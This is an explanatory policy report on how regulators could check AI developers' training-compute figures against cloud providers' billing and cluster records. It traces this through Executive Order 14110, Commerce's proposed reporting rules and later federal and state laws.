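# Cross-checking AI developers' reported training compute against cloud provider records

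## What a developer's report and a cloud provider's records contain

Some AI laws put extra duties on a company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU AI Act and was 10^26 in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US presidential order that is no longer in force. Regulators mostly learn how much computation a model took from its developer, the company that trained it. But many developers rent their hardware from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which keep their own records of what they rented out, to whom and for how long. Cross-checking means comparing the developer's figure with those records.

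### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single calculation, usually the multiplication or addition of two numbers. During training, software feeds examples through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine what the model produces. One such job is called a training run. A released model can be the product of several runs, typically a long first stage called pre-training followed by shorter stages of post-training.

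Developers run these jobs on AI accelerators, chips that do very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's widely used H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. A node is a single computer containing several accelerators. Linked nodes make up a cluster, and a data centre houses the clusters.

No training run reaches the theoretical peak, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called its utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that utilisation usually lies between 20% and 60% for language models. It puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which ran on 16,384 H100s, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That many chips would need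 a little over two months to do this at 40% utilisation and more than four months at 20%, so somebody who knows only the chips and the dates can make only a rough estimate of the compute used.

Few models have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the first was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and projects that there will be about 30 by the start of 2027.

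Lawmakers use training compute as a rough sign of what a model can do, because models trained with more of it have generally performed better. Erben and colleagues also list practical advantages: a developer can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing the model, and a high figure identifies the companies with the most money. The main objection is that the link to capability has weakened. Pre-training once made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), but developers have since found large gains elsewhere. OpenAI's o1 was probably its GPT-4o model plus some training in step-by-step reasoning, which likely used less than 10% as much compute as the original pre-training. It scored 77% on a test of hard science questions where GPT-4o scored 48%. Letting a finished model work for longer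 on each question also helps, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of threshold rules, found none that attaches a duty to that. However, making up for less training in this way takes much more output. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models a factor of ten apart in training compute and found that the smaller-compute group needed 1.6 million tokens (word fragments) of output to reach a score that the other group reached with about 111,000. Compute therefore still works as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, though it is a poor way to rank them, and someone has to be able to check the figure as long as legal duties depend on it.

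### What the developer holds

The developer is the obvious party to ask about training compute, but it has a stake in the answer. Under the EU AI Act, a figure below the compute threshold can spare it from notifying the Commission, assessing the model for systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

A developer can calculate training compute in two ways. One uses the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens in the training data. The other uses the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation. Developers tend to keep the details of a model's design and data secret, and a cloud provider has no independent knowledge of either. The developer's report and the provider's records overlap in the hardware method, because the provider knows how many chips it assigned, of what type and for how long.

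The developer's report and the provider's records overlap only partly. An invoice does not show utilisation or the number format used. An H100-class chip's peak speed is roughly twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a regulator who uses the data sheet's speed for the wrong format will get a compute estimate that is off by a factor of about two, even if everyone reported accurately.

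To support its figure, a developer should have logs of chip activity over the whole run, descriptions of the model's architecture, statistics on the training data and a plan of the training stages. Few developers publish their training compute, but Erben and colleagues reason that any large developer will keep careful internal accounts of it because it costs so much. The raw logs may be too large to hand over, and in a cluster of 100,000 chips a piece of hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators instead accept averages for chip numbers and utilisation, along with the total running time.

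The developer also holds the checkpoints, saved copies of the model's parameters from which training can continue. With these and the run logs, it can show which jobs led to the released model and which it abandoned. A cloud provider cannot reconstruct that from rental data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A customer's total hours can therefore represent far more compute than the training of any model it releases.

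Two honestly reported figures for the same run can also differ, because training software often repeats a calculation instead of storing the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes model FLOP, which counts only the unique operations, from hardware FLOP, which includes the repeats. Unless a regulator specifies in advance which one the developer should report, a reading from the chips can wrongly suggest under-reporting.

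### What the cloud provider holds

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of cloud providers' data. It sorts the data that providers have, or could have, into five levels, from the customer's name down to the code the customer runs. It draws on providers' privacy policies and public documents, and on six interviews with large and small commercial providers.

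| Level | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
| Billing | Hardware configuration ordered, hours of use | Yes, to charge for the service | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to monitor and maintain the service | In part, probably with a loss of performance |
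| Node | How busy the accelerators' cores and memory are | Some do | In part, probably with a loss of performance |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings of the run | No | Depends on how the check works |

A cross-check relies mainly on billing data, since every provider has it and a customer can barely tamper with it. The usual unit is the accelerator-hour, which is one chip allocated to one customer for one hour. Providers bill some nodes on demand, by the second or the hour, and reserve others under contract for days or months. Multiplying the accelerator-hours by the chips' peak speed gives the most computation a customer could have done on what it rented. The records don't show what the customer did with the chips, which may have sat idle or answered chatbot queries.

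Cluster-level records narrow this down a little. A map of the network shows whether two nodes could communicate, and so whether they could have worked on the same job. Traffic in and out of the cluster may indicate that nodes elsewhere took part. Power readings distinguish busy chips from idle ones, but power is not proportional to computation, so estimating FLOP from these readings requires device-specific calibration.

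At the node level, a provider can come close to measuring utilisation directly. Accelerators contain performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events such as executed instructions. Breaking down the instruction counts by number format would also show whether the computation used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. But Heim and colleagues say that monitoring an individual customer this closely is unusual, and that a provider's terms of service would have to state it explicitly. It is also difficult on "bare metal" rentals, where the customer controls all the software on the machine.

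Cloud providers normally see nothing more detailed than this, because they do not look at customers' code and data without permission unless they need to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them. A provider could therefore report that a customer ran 16,000 chips at full capacity for ten weeks without knowing how many parameters the model had, or whether it was one model or five. Some newer chips have a sealed-off mode, known as confidential computing, that might one day let a customer prove a single fact about a job while keeping the rest hidden. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated it for this use in production.

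It is hard to tell from outside how well this description fits a given provider. No major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use, and the interviews date from October 2023 to February 2024. How long a provider keeps each kind of record depends on its own policies and legal duties. A regulator would have to ask each provider about its procedures and retention periods.

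### Four roles for a provider, and a separate duty to report

Heim and colleagues describe four jobs that a cloud provider could do in support of AI rules:

- As a *securer*, it protects models and data from theft, with everything from locks and guards to network defences.
- As a *record keeper*, it collects and stores high-level information about its customers and their use of the hardware, much of which it gathers anyway.
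- As a *verifier*, it actively checks who a customer is, what kind of job the customer is running, and whether the amount of computation fits what the customer has reported.
- As an *enforcer*, it restricts or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

A cross-check needs the record keeping and at least some of the verification. The paper rates record keeping as highly feasible with existing tools and estimating a large job's computation as feasible.

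None of these jobs requires the provider to report anything to the government, so the paper treats reporting separately. A provider could keep records and release them only in response to a warrant or some other existing legal power. A regulator might instead require it to report large training runs without being asked.

The choice affects who does the comparing. In one arrangement that Heim and colleagues sketch, the developer declares its use to the cloud provider, which checks the declaration against its own records and reports only the inconsistencies. This keeps most customer data from the government, but the regulator has to rely on the judgement of a company that is being asked to report a very large customer. Alternatively, the provider could send its numbers to the regulator. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that, for US export controls, cloud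 providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year, supported by billing and utilisation records. The reports would go to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of those controls. Such a report would suit a limit on how much computing a customer may buy. For a threshold that applies to a single model, the regulator would still have to work out how much of the customer's total went into that model.

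A full cross-check takes roughly these steps:

1. Settle who must report what, and which records the authority can lawfully obtain.
2. Get the developer's figure, together with the inputs and the counting method behind it.
3. Get the cloud provider's records for the same company and period, and work out the most computation the rented hardware could have performed.
4. Take out the hours that went to other work, and add any part of the training that ran elsewhere.
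5. Tie what remains to the stages and checkpoints of the model in question.
6. Compare the two figures and ask for an explanation of any gap that measurement error cannot account for.

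## Deciding who reports what: the design of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.2 of the order required both AI developers and the companies that hold the hardware to report to the government, which in principle could have checked one set of reports against the other. For most large training runs, however, the government would have received a description from the developer or the cloud provider, but not both.

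### The clauses of section 4.2

The Federal Register published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2(a)(i) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". Roughly, this means a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

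Such a company had to report its current and planned training and how it protected that work from attack. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters) and how it secured them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour such as help with making biological weapons.

The amount of training compute determined whether a company had to report, but the order did not expressly require the company to disclose that figure or its calculations. Commerce could have treated the figure as part of the "activities related to training" that a developer had to describe, or asked for it separately.

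Clause 4.2(a)(ii) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied to cloud providers as well as to developers with their own data centres. It did not require providers to name the customers using a cluster or to give the dates and sizes of their jobs.

Clause 4.2(b) told Commerce to define which models and clusters counted, and set thresholds to use in the meantime:

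- for models in general, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, from machines in a single data centre linked by networking of over 100 Gbit/s.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* compares the thresholds with existing models and hardware. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the general threshold but about three times the biological one. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s running at peak 16-bit speed.

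Clause 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report had to include at least the foreign person's identity and the existence of the training run. Related clauses extended the scheme to foreign companies that resell US cloud services.

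The interim test for these reports was stricter than the one for developers. A run had to exceed 10^26 operations and also take place on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A run could meet the first condition but not the second. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s would pass 10^26 operations in about 58 days, but their combined 16-bit peak is only half the cluster threshold. At 8-bit speeds, the same cluster would be right at the threshold, and the order did not specify a number format. A provider and a regulator who agreed on all the facts could therefore have disagreed about whether such a run was reportable.

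Section 4.2(c) set no lower threshold for biological models. About 1,000 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in three days at 40% utilisation. A US developer training a biological model this way on rented chips would have had to report the model, but the provider would not have had to report the cluster because it was far too small. A foreign developer could have trained the same model on a US cloud without either the developer or the provider having to report anything.

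The clauses also differed in how soon they could take effect. Commerce had 90 days to impose the duties in 4.2(a), but in that time it only had to propose regulations under 4.2(c), and these would then have to go through public comment.

### Who would have reported what

The order's text refers simply to "companies" developing models, without limiting this to American ones. Commerce supplied the limit when it proposed a rule to carry out 4.2(a), which appeared in the Federal Register (2024). The duties would fall on "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and individuals located in the United States. A company incorporated abroad would normally fall outside this. With that limit, the duties look like this for runs and clusters above the thresholds:

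| | Hardware rented from a US cloud provider | Hardware the developer owns |
|---|---|---|
| **US developer** | The developer reports its training activity, weights and test results. The provider reports the existence, location and total capacity of the cluster. | The developer reports on both the model and the cluster. No other company reports. |
| **Foreign developer** | The developer usually reports nothing. The provider reports the customer's identity and the existence of the run, as well as the cluster's capacity. | Usually nobody reports. A subsidiary formed under US law would report any runs and clusters of its own. |

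The top left cell matters most for checking US developers, because it has two companies with separate knowledge of the same hardware. But the provider reports only an inventory of that hardware. If a developer reported a run at a named data centre, Commerce could check whether a big enough cluster existed there, which would catch a crude fabrication. It could not tell how much of the cluster the developer had rented, or for how long. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40% utilisation, could complete about a dozen runs of 10^26 operations in a year, and its capacity report would be the same if it had completed none. The inventory would be more useful as a list of providers to question, and Heim and colleagues value it mainly for identifying these companies. They add that the threshold was too high to catch every cluster capable of training a frontier model.

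It is also unclear whether a customer that rented an entire cluster would have had to report it. The order's definitions do not cover "acquire" or "possess", so under one reading both the customer and the cluster's owner would have had to report it.

For foreign customers, the provider would have reported the run but the developer usually had no duty to, so Commerce would have had nothing to compare the provider's figure to. That figure would also have been weak evidence of the compute actually used, because it was a forecast. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed cloud rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required a provider to file within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it, and to include the "estimated number of computational operations" and the dates on which it expected the run to start and finish. A provider that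 does not look inside its customers' jobs would probably take these estimates from the customer. The rule would have required a correction if a report turned out to have been inaccurate when filed, but not a final figure once the run had ended. Commerce could have asked for more information where it saw a national security concern.

The rule did not treat a US cloud company's foreign subsidiary as a US provider, so a developer could avoid the provider's report by renting from the subsidiary. The rule also excluded wholly foreign clouds, unless they were reselling a US service.

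Dual reporting, in which the developer and the infrastructure provider each report the same large run to the authority, could still have happened in a few cases. The cloud rule covered transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". A foreign AI company might have set up a US subsidiary that rented chips from a US provider to train a model for its parent. The subsidiary would have had to report as a developer because it was a covered US person, and the provider would have had to report because the run was on behalf of a foreign person. One of the rule's own examples is less useful for cross-checking because both reports would have come from the same company. In that example, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, using its own equipment in somebody else's building. It would have had to report the run under the cloud rule and again as the developer.

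### Two legal powers with different limits

The order relied on two different statutes, and their limits go some way towards explaining the split.

Clause 4.2(a) used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to obtain information and reports from "any person", and to inspect their books and records, where this is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. The section specifically covers studies of whether the US industrial base can support the national defence, and Commerce presented the AI reports as such a study. Commerce explained in its Federal Register proposal that the government needed to know how many US companies were building these models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence suppliers to use. A laboratory in another country is not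 part of the US industrial base, so it makes sense that Commerce limited the duties to US persons.

Clause 4.2(c) relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. The president can use it only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Clause 4.2(c) used the emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared in 2015. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section, the president can regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and require any person to keep records of those dealings and report on them. In his letter to Congress accompanying the order, reproduced in The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden described the cloud clauses as record-keeping and reporting requirements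 about foreign users and foreign resellers.

This power easily covers a foreign company renting chips from an American cloud. But when an American company does the same, there is ordinarily no foreign interest in the transaction, and so no obvious basis for requiring a report. The power Biden used to obtain reports on individual runs therefore did not extend to the domestic customers whose figures a regulator would most want to check.

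That accounts for only part of the gap. The Defense Production Act applies to "any person", and the order had already used it to make cloud providers report their clusters. On its face, the Act would also have let Commerce require those providers to report which US customers had used the clusters for very large jobs, if it could connect the information to the state of the industrial base. Commerce might also have demanded billing records case by case, since section 705 allows subpoenas and inspections. A provider could have objected that its customers' rental hours have little to do with defence supply, and it is hard to say how a court would have ruled. The order did not use the Act in these ways, which looks more like a choice than a legal necessity.

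### Was the order meant to allow cross-checking?

It is fair to object that this criticism judges the order by a standard it never adopted. The stated aim of 4.2(a) was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which has little to do with checking developers' compute figures. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its proposed rule for developers, it gave the purposes as safety, reliability, resistance to cyberattack and limiting misuse by foreign adversaries and others. Clause 4.2(c) was meant to find foreign users who might use American computing power for malicious ends.

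For those purposes the division of labour is sensible. The developer has the test results and controls the weights, and a cloud provider could add little about either. When the developer is foreign, the US cloud provider may be the only company involved that the US government can easily compel to answer. The order used compute mainly as a very coarse way to pick out who should report. Morrison Foerster, citing *Time*, reports a Biden administration official's remark that the government chose a threshold just above the models of the day to catch the next generation. Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters, few enough for an official to call each one.

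The objection shows that the order did not fail at one of its own goals, but it does less to show that the design was adequate. A company that estimated its training run at 9 × 10^25 operations had no duty under the general threshold to report the model, and Commerce would have had no routine source of information to check that estimate against. Without the report, the government would also not receive the test results and security measures it did want. While the order was still in force, Heim and colleagues noted that it did not address how anyone would verify developers' reports. They proposed that cloud providers identify domestic customers working at the frontier and keep records that Commerce could use for validation.

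### The fields that both reports would need

A regulator would need more than a duty on each side, because two reports about the same run are useful only if somebody can tell that they are about the same run. That takes at least five pieces of information in both reports. The cloud rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 included some of them on the provider's side:

| Field | What the regulator needs it for | In the proposed cloud report? |
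|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Finding the two reports that belong together | Yes, including the customer's ultimate owner |
| Start and end dates | Lining up the run with the rental period | Expected dates only |
| Chip type and count | Looking up the peak speed and checking the scale | Main chip type, but no count |
| Accelerator-hours | Working out the most computation the chips could have performed | No |
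| Run identifier | Telling one job from another | No |

Customer identity can be hard to match because the name on a cloud contract may be that of a subsidiary, so the developer's report would have to list every company that rented hardware for the run. The proposed rule was also weaker for domestic customers, because providers would collect a name, address and payment details from everybody but would have to verify the identity only of foreign customers and foreign owners.

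A regulator cannot always calculate accelerator-hours from the dates and the number of chips, because a rental can grow or shrink during a run. If a customer finished with 16,000 chips but averaged 12,000 over the period, multiplying the final number by the length of the rental would overstate the hours by a third. The provider's billing system should already contain the right total, so the provider would need to collect little new information for this field.

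The proposed report included an estimate of total operations, the figure a regulator ultimately cares about, but not the chip count and hours needed to see how the provider had calculated it. If the estimate came from the customer, a match with the developer's report would show only that the customer had given the provider and the regulator the same figure.

The run identifier is the only field that neither company would produce in ordinary business. Since a provider usually cannot see which of a customer's chips served which model, the developer would have to create a code for each large run, attach it to the relevant reservations, and include it in its own report. If a run used several providers, each would report the same code, and the regulator could add up their hours. A developer could attach the wrong code or leave it off, and the provider often could not tell. But the hours with and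 without codes must still add up to the total on the customer's bill. To make a run look smaller, a developer would have to leave a large block of expensive chip time unlabelled or assign it to another job, and the regulator could ask what that time was for.

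## How US reporting was carried out, dropped and partly replaced

Before President Trump revoked the order, the Commerce Department carried out only one part of section 4.2, a mandatory survey of AI developers. It also proposed two rules, one for cloud providers and one for developers and cluster owners, but there is no sign that it finalised either. Other federal and state arrangements have since partly replaced these measures, but as of December 2026, none gives an authority both a developer's compute figure and a cloud provider's record of the same training run.

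### The survey and the cloud rule of January 2024

The order gave Commerce until 28 January 2024 to require reports from developers. On 26 January the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. The Bureau already used the Defense Production Act to survey industries that matter to national defence, so it could send this survey without first writing a new regulation.

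The Bureau mentions the survey only briefly, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It says it collected information responsive to clause 4.2(a), but not whether this included compute figures. The survey went only to companies the Bureau already knew about, so it would have missed any developer that nobody in government had heard of. Cloud providers were not sending in customer reports that might have revealed such a developer.

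On 29 January Commerce published its proposed cloud rule, which had two main parts. The first would have required US providers to run a customer identification programme, verifying a foreign customer's identity before opening an account and keeping the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The second was the 15-day report on large foreign training runs.

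The text of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) contains no compute threshold. Commerce would have set the technical conditions in separate interpretive rules. A provider's duty to report depended on "knowledge", a term borrowed from export control law, where being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. A provider therefore couldn't have avoided reporting just by not asking why a foreign AI company wanted 50,000 chips for two months.

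Each provider would also have had to certify its programme every year and describe the tools it used to detect reportable training runs. These descriptions would have helped with cross-checking by showing how much an authority could infer from the absence of a report. If a provider monitors its large clusters closely and reports nothing, there was probably no reportable run, but the lack of a report is almost no evidence when the provider has no way to detect such runs. Commerce could have exempted a provider with strong measures against abuse from the customer identification rules, but not from reporting training runs.

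Cloud providers could face a civil fine of up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At an illustrative price of $2 per accelerator-hour, renting 50,000 chips for 58 days costs about $139 million, so the fine for failing to report that rental could have reached $278 million. Wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison. Developers had more to gain from a false figure but would have faced a much smaller fine. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act sets a maximum fine of $10,000 and a year in prison for wilfully failing to provide required information.

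### Quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed to follow its one-off survey with regular reporting. A US company would have had to notify the Bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was conducting a training run above the threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months of that date. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one.

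The first notification only had to identify the activity, so most of the useful information would have come from the follow-up questions. These had to cover the topics in the order but could go beyond them. The Bureau could therefore have asked for a run's total compute, accelerator-hours and cloud providers without amending the rule. But developers would not have known in advance which records to keep.

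It's less clear whether the Bureau would have received a final compute figure. Its introduction to the proposal describes reports on both the quarter just ended and future plans, but the clause on what a notification must identify mentions only activities planned for the next six months. A planned total is of limited use for cross-checking because developers extend some runs and abandon others. The Bureau could have asked for the final figure in later questions, but the rule didn't require it to.

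A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop filing. This would have given the Bureau nearly two years of statements to check if it had doubts. But the duty applied only to companies that had already notified the Bureau of a large run or cluster, so a developer that always kept its runs just under the threshold would never have filed anything.

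The general model threshold stayed at 10^26 operations, but several technical conditions differed from the order's or filled in gaps:

- The network linking a cluster's machines had to run at more than 300 Gbit/s, up from 100. This would have excluded some clusters built with older equipment.
- The order counted only machines in a single data centre. The proposed definition left this condition out, so it could arguably have covered a cluster spread over neighbouring buildings.
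- A cluster's theoretical speed had to be its speed for AI training "without sparsity". Chipmakers often advertise a figure about twice as high that applies only when many of the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a set pattern. Excluding that figure keeps the cluster threshold at about 100,000 H100s instead of 50,000.
- Multiplying two numbers and adding a third counted as two operations. Without this convention, two companies could report figures for the same run that differed by a factor of two.
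- The Bureau left models trained mainly on biological data, with their lower threshold of 10^23, to a separate survey.

These changes would have removed some, but not all, of the innocent reasons for two figures to disagree. The proposal still did not specify a number format for measuring a cluster's speed. It defined training to include fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but did not specify whether a developer should add up the stages of one model or treat each as a separate run.

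The Bureau estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It expected zero to 15 companies to report. If 15 did, each would spend an average of about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's time.

### Objections to the rules, and requests for more

Commerce asked the public about customer identification in 2021, long before it proposed reports on training runs, and received 21 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary in the cloud proposal, most commenters thought the requirements would burden providers. Many wanted rules that would help law enforcement get data from companies that register domain names, which had become harder since the EU's data protection law took effect. Others wanted the handling of customers' data to comply with European and Californian privacy law. Providers had no standard set of customer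 information, although they normally collected an email address and a payment method. Many commenters supported broad record keeping, and some opposed any exemptions. Others thought malicious users would be clever enough to get around identity checks.

That last objection is more convincing for the hacking that Commerce had in mind in 2021 than for large training runs. A criminal can rent a few servers with a stolen card, but a customer that wants tens of thousands of accelerators will usually have to negotiate a contract. Some commenters also warned that if Commerce could restrict particular foreign customers, those customers would move to foreign clouds. This objection applies better to training runs, because a developer could also move to avoid a report if it could find enough chips elsewhere.

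Commenters on the developer rule again complained about burden, and also raised confidentiality. The Bureau's own estimate suggests the burden would be small for companies of this size, though it may not include the cost of keeping detailed logs in case the Bureau asked for them. Confidentiality is a more serious concern. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, yet the proposal had companies send their notifications by email. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, but that would not protect it from theft.

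Some supporters wanted the government to also create both a registry of advanced chips and protected channels through which workers could report problems. A registry would help with a cross-check by showing who owned the chips and where they were, but not who had rented them. A protected channel could reveal something that neither rental records nor a registry would contain, such as an instruction to leave a stage of training out of the reported total. It would depend on somebody being willing to use it, so it could add to a cross-check but not replace one.

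### After the revocation

According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Commerce had not finalised either rule by then and does not appear to have done so since. In July 2026 the Service described federal AI policy as focused largely on voluntary testing and partnerships with companies, which is consistent with neither rule having taken effect.

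It is harder to establish whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposals. A March 2025 copy of AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, listed the U.S. Department of Commerce cloud rule as proposed but not enacted, only two months after the revocation. A proposed rule has no legal force, so Commerce could leave it alone. It did have to act on the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chip exports that it had issued in January 2025. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and it formally rescinded it in November 2026.

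The revocation left some of the legal powers behind the two rules in place. Commerce's authority to survey developers came from the Defense Production Act, and a 2012 order had delegated it to the department. The 2023 order directed Commerce to use this existing authority for AI.

The cloud rule's customer identification requirement rested mainly on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The revocation of Biden's order did not affect Executive Order 13984, which appears to be still in force, so Commerce could still finish that part of the rule. The requirement to report training runs came from section 4.2(c) of Biden's order and lost its specific mandate in January 2025. If only the customer identification requirement took effect, an American cloud provider would know who its foreign customers were but would not have to report that one of them had trained a large model.

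### Federal and state arrangements in December 2026

The table shows what each main current arrangement provides that might help with a cross-check. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Arrangement | From developers | From cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Early access to some models, if the developer agrees | No report on training runs |
| White House accord | Outside audits, under standards still to come | No known report on customers' runs |
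| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports, serious incidents | Nothing about customers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Nothing about customers |
| November 2026 export rule | No report on training runs | Licence applications for some computing capacity |

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, is the closest federal successor to the reporting scheme, but it works very differently. In it, Trump rejects "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. The order invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government decides which models qualify through a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities.

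The arrangement covers models based on their abilities, so a developer can't avoid it by understating training compute, and the government has no compute threshold to enforce. This is arguably a better test than compute for a regulator mainly worried about cyberattacks, but it doesn't help with a law that still depends on the compute figure. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. The answers could let officials estimate compute from the number of parameters and tokens, but the order does not require a matching report from the cloud provider.

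Little is public about how the scheme works. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The think tank argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. This argument has some merit, since the administration made Anthropic suspend access to one of its advanced models. A government with that much leverage could probably get compute figures just by asking, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether anybody checked those figures against rental records.

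The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. An auditor hired by a developer could compare the developer's training logs with its cloud invoices without a new reporting law. But the audit would have to cover compute, and the auditor would be relying on documents supplied by the developer unless the cloud provider confirmed them directly. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, are not among the six companies.

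At state level, the design that came closest to supporting a cross-check never became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have placed duties on anybody operating a large computing cluster. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator would have had to:

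- obtain the customer's identity and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- keep records of when the customer accessed the cluster, and from which internet addresses;
- keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

Unlike the federal cloud rule, this requirement applied to American customers as well as foreign ones. The Attorney General would also have received yearly compliance statements from developers, and so could have compared them with operators' records on the same companies. But those records did not have to include the number of chips, the accelerator-hours or the total operations. The Attorney General could have used them to decide which customers to investigate, but would still have needed billing records to check the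 size of a run. Operators would also have recorded what customers intended to do, and a customer planning to hide a run could have lied about that.

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes the original training and later fine-tuning or other material modifications. All frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. The law doesn't require developers to publish the compute figure, and it has no counterpart to SB 1047's duties on cluster operators.

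SB 53 protects employees who report violations, but only those responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Supporters of the federal rule had wanted broader protection. An engineer who knows how many chips a training run used may not qualify, though other employment laws could still apply.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, close to California's law. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it uses the 10^26 threshold but does not require cloud providers to report who has trained a model that large. In both states, as under Executive Order 14110, the government would need some other reason to investigate a developer that says its model is below the threshold.

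### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The newest federal rule does apply to data centres that rent out chips, but for a different purpose. US law already restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security had taken the position since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not itself subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import the chips could therefore rent them in another country. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route.

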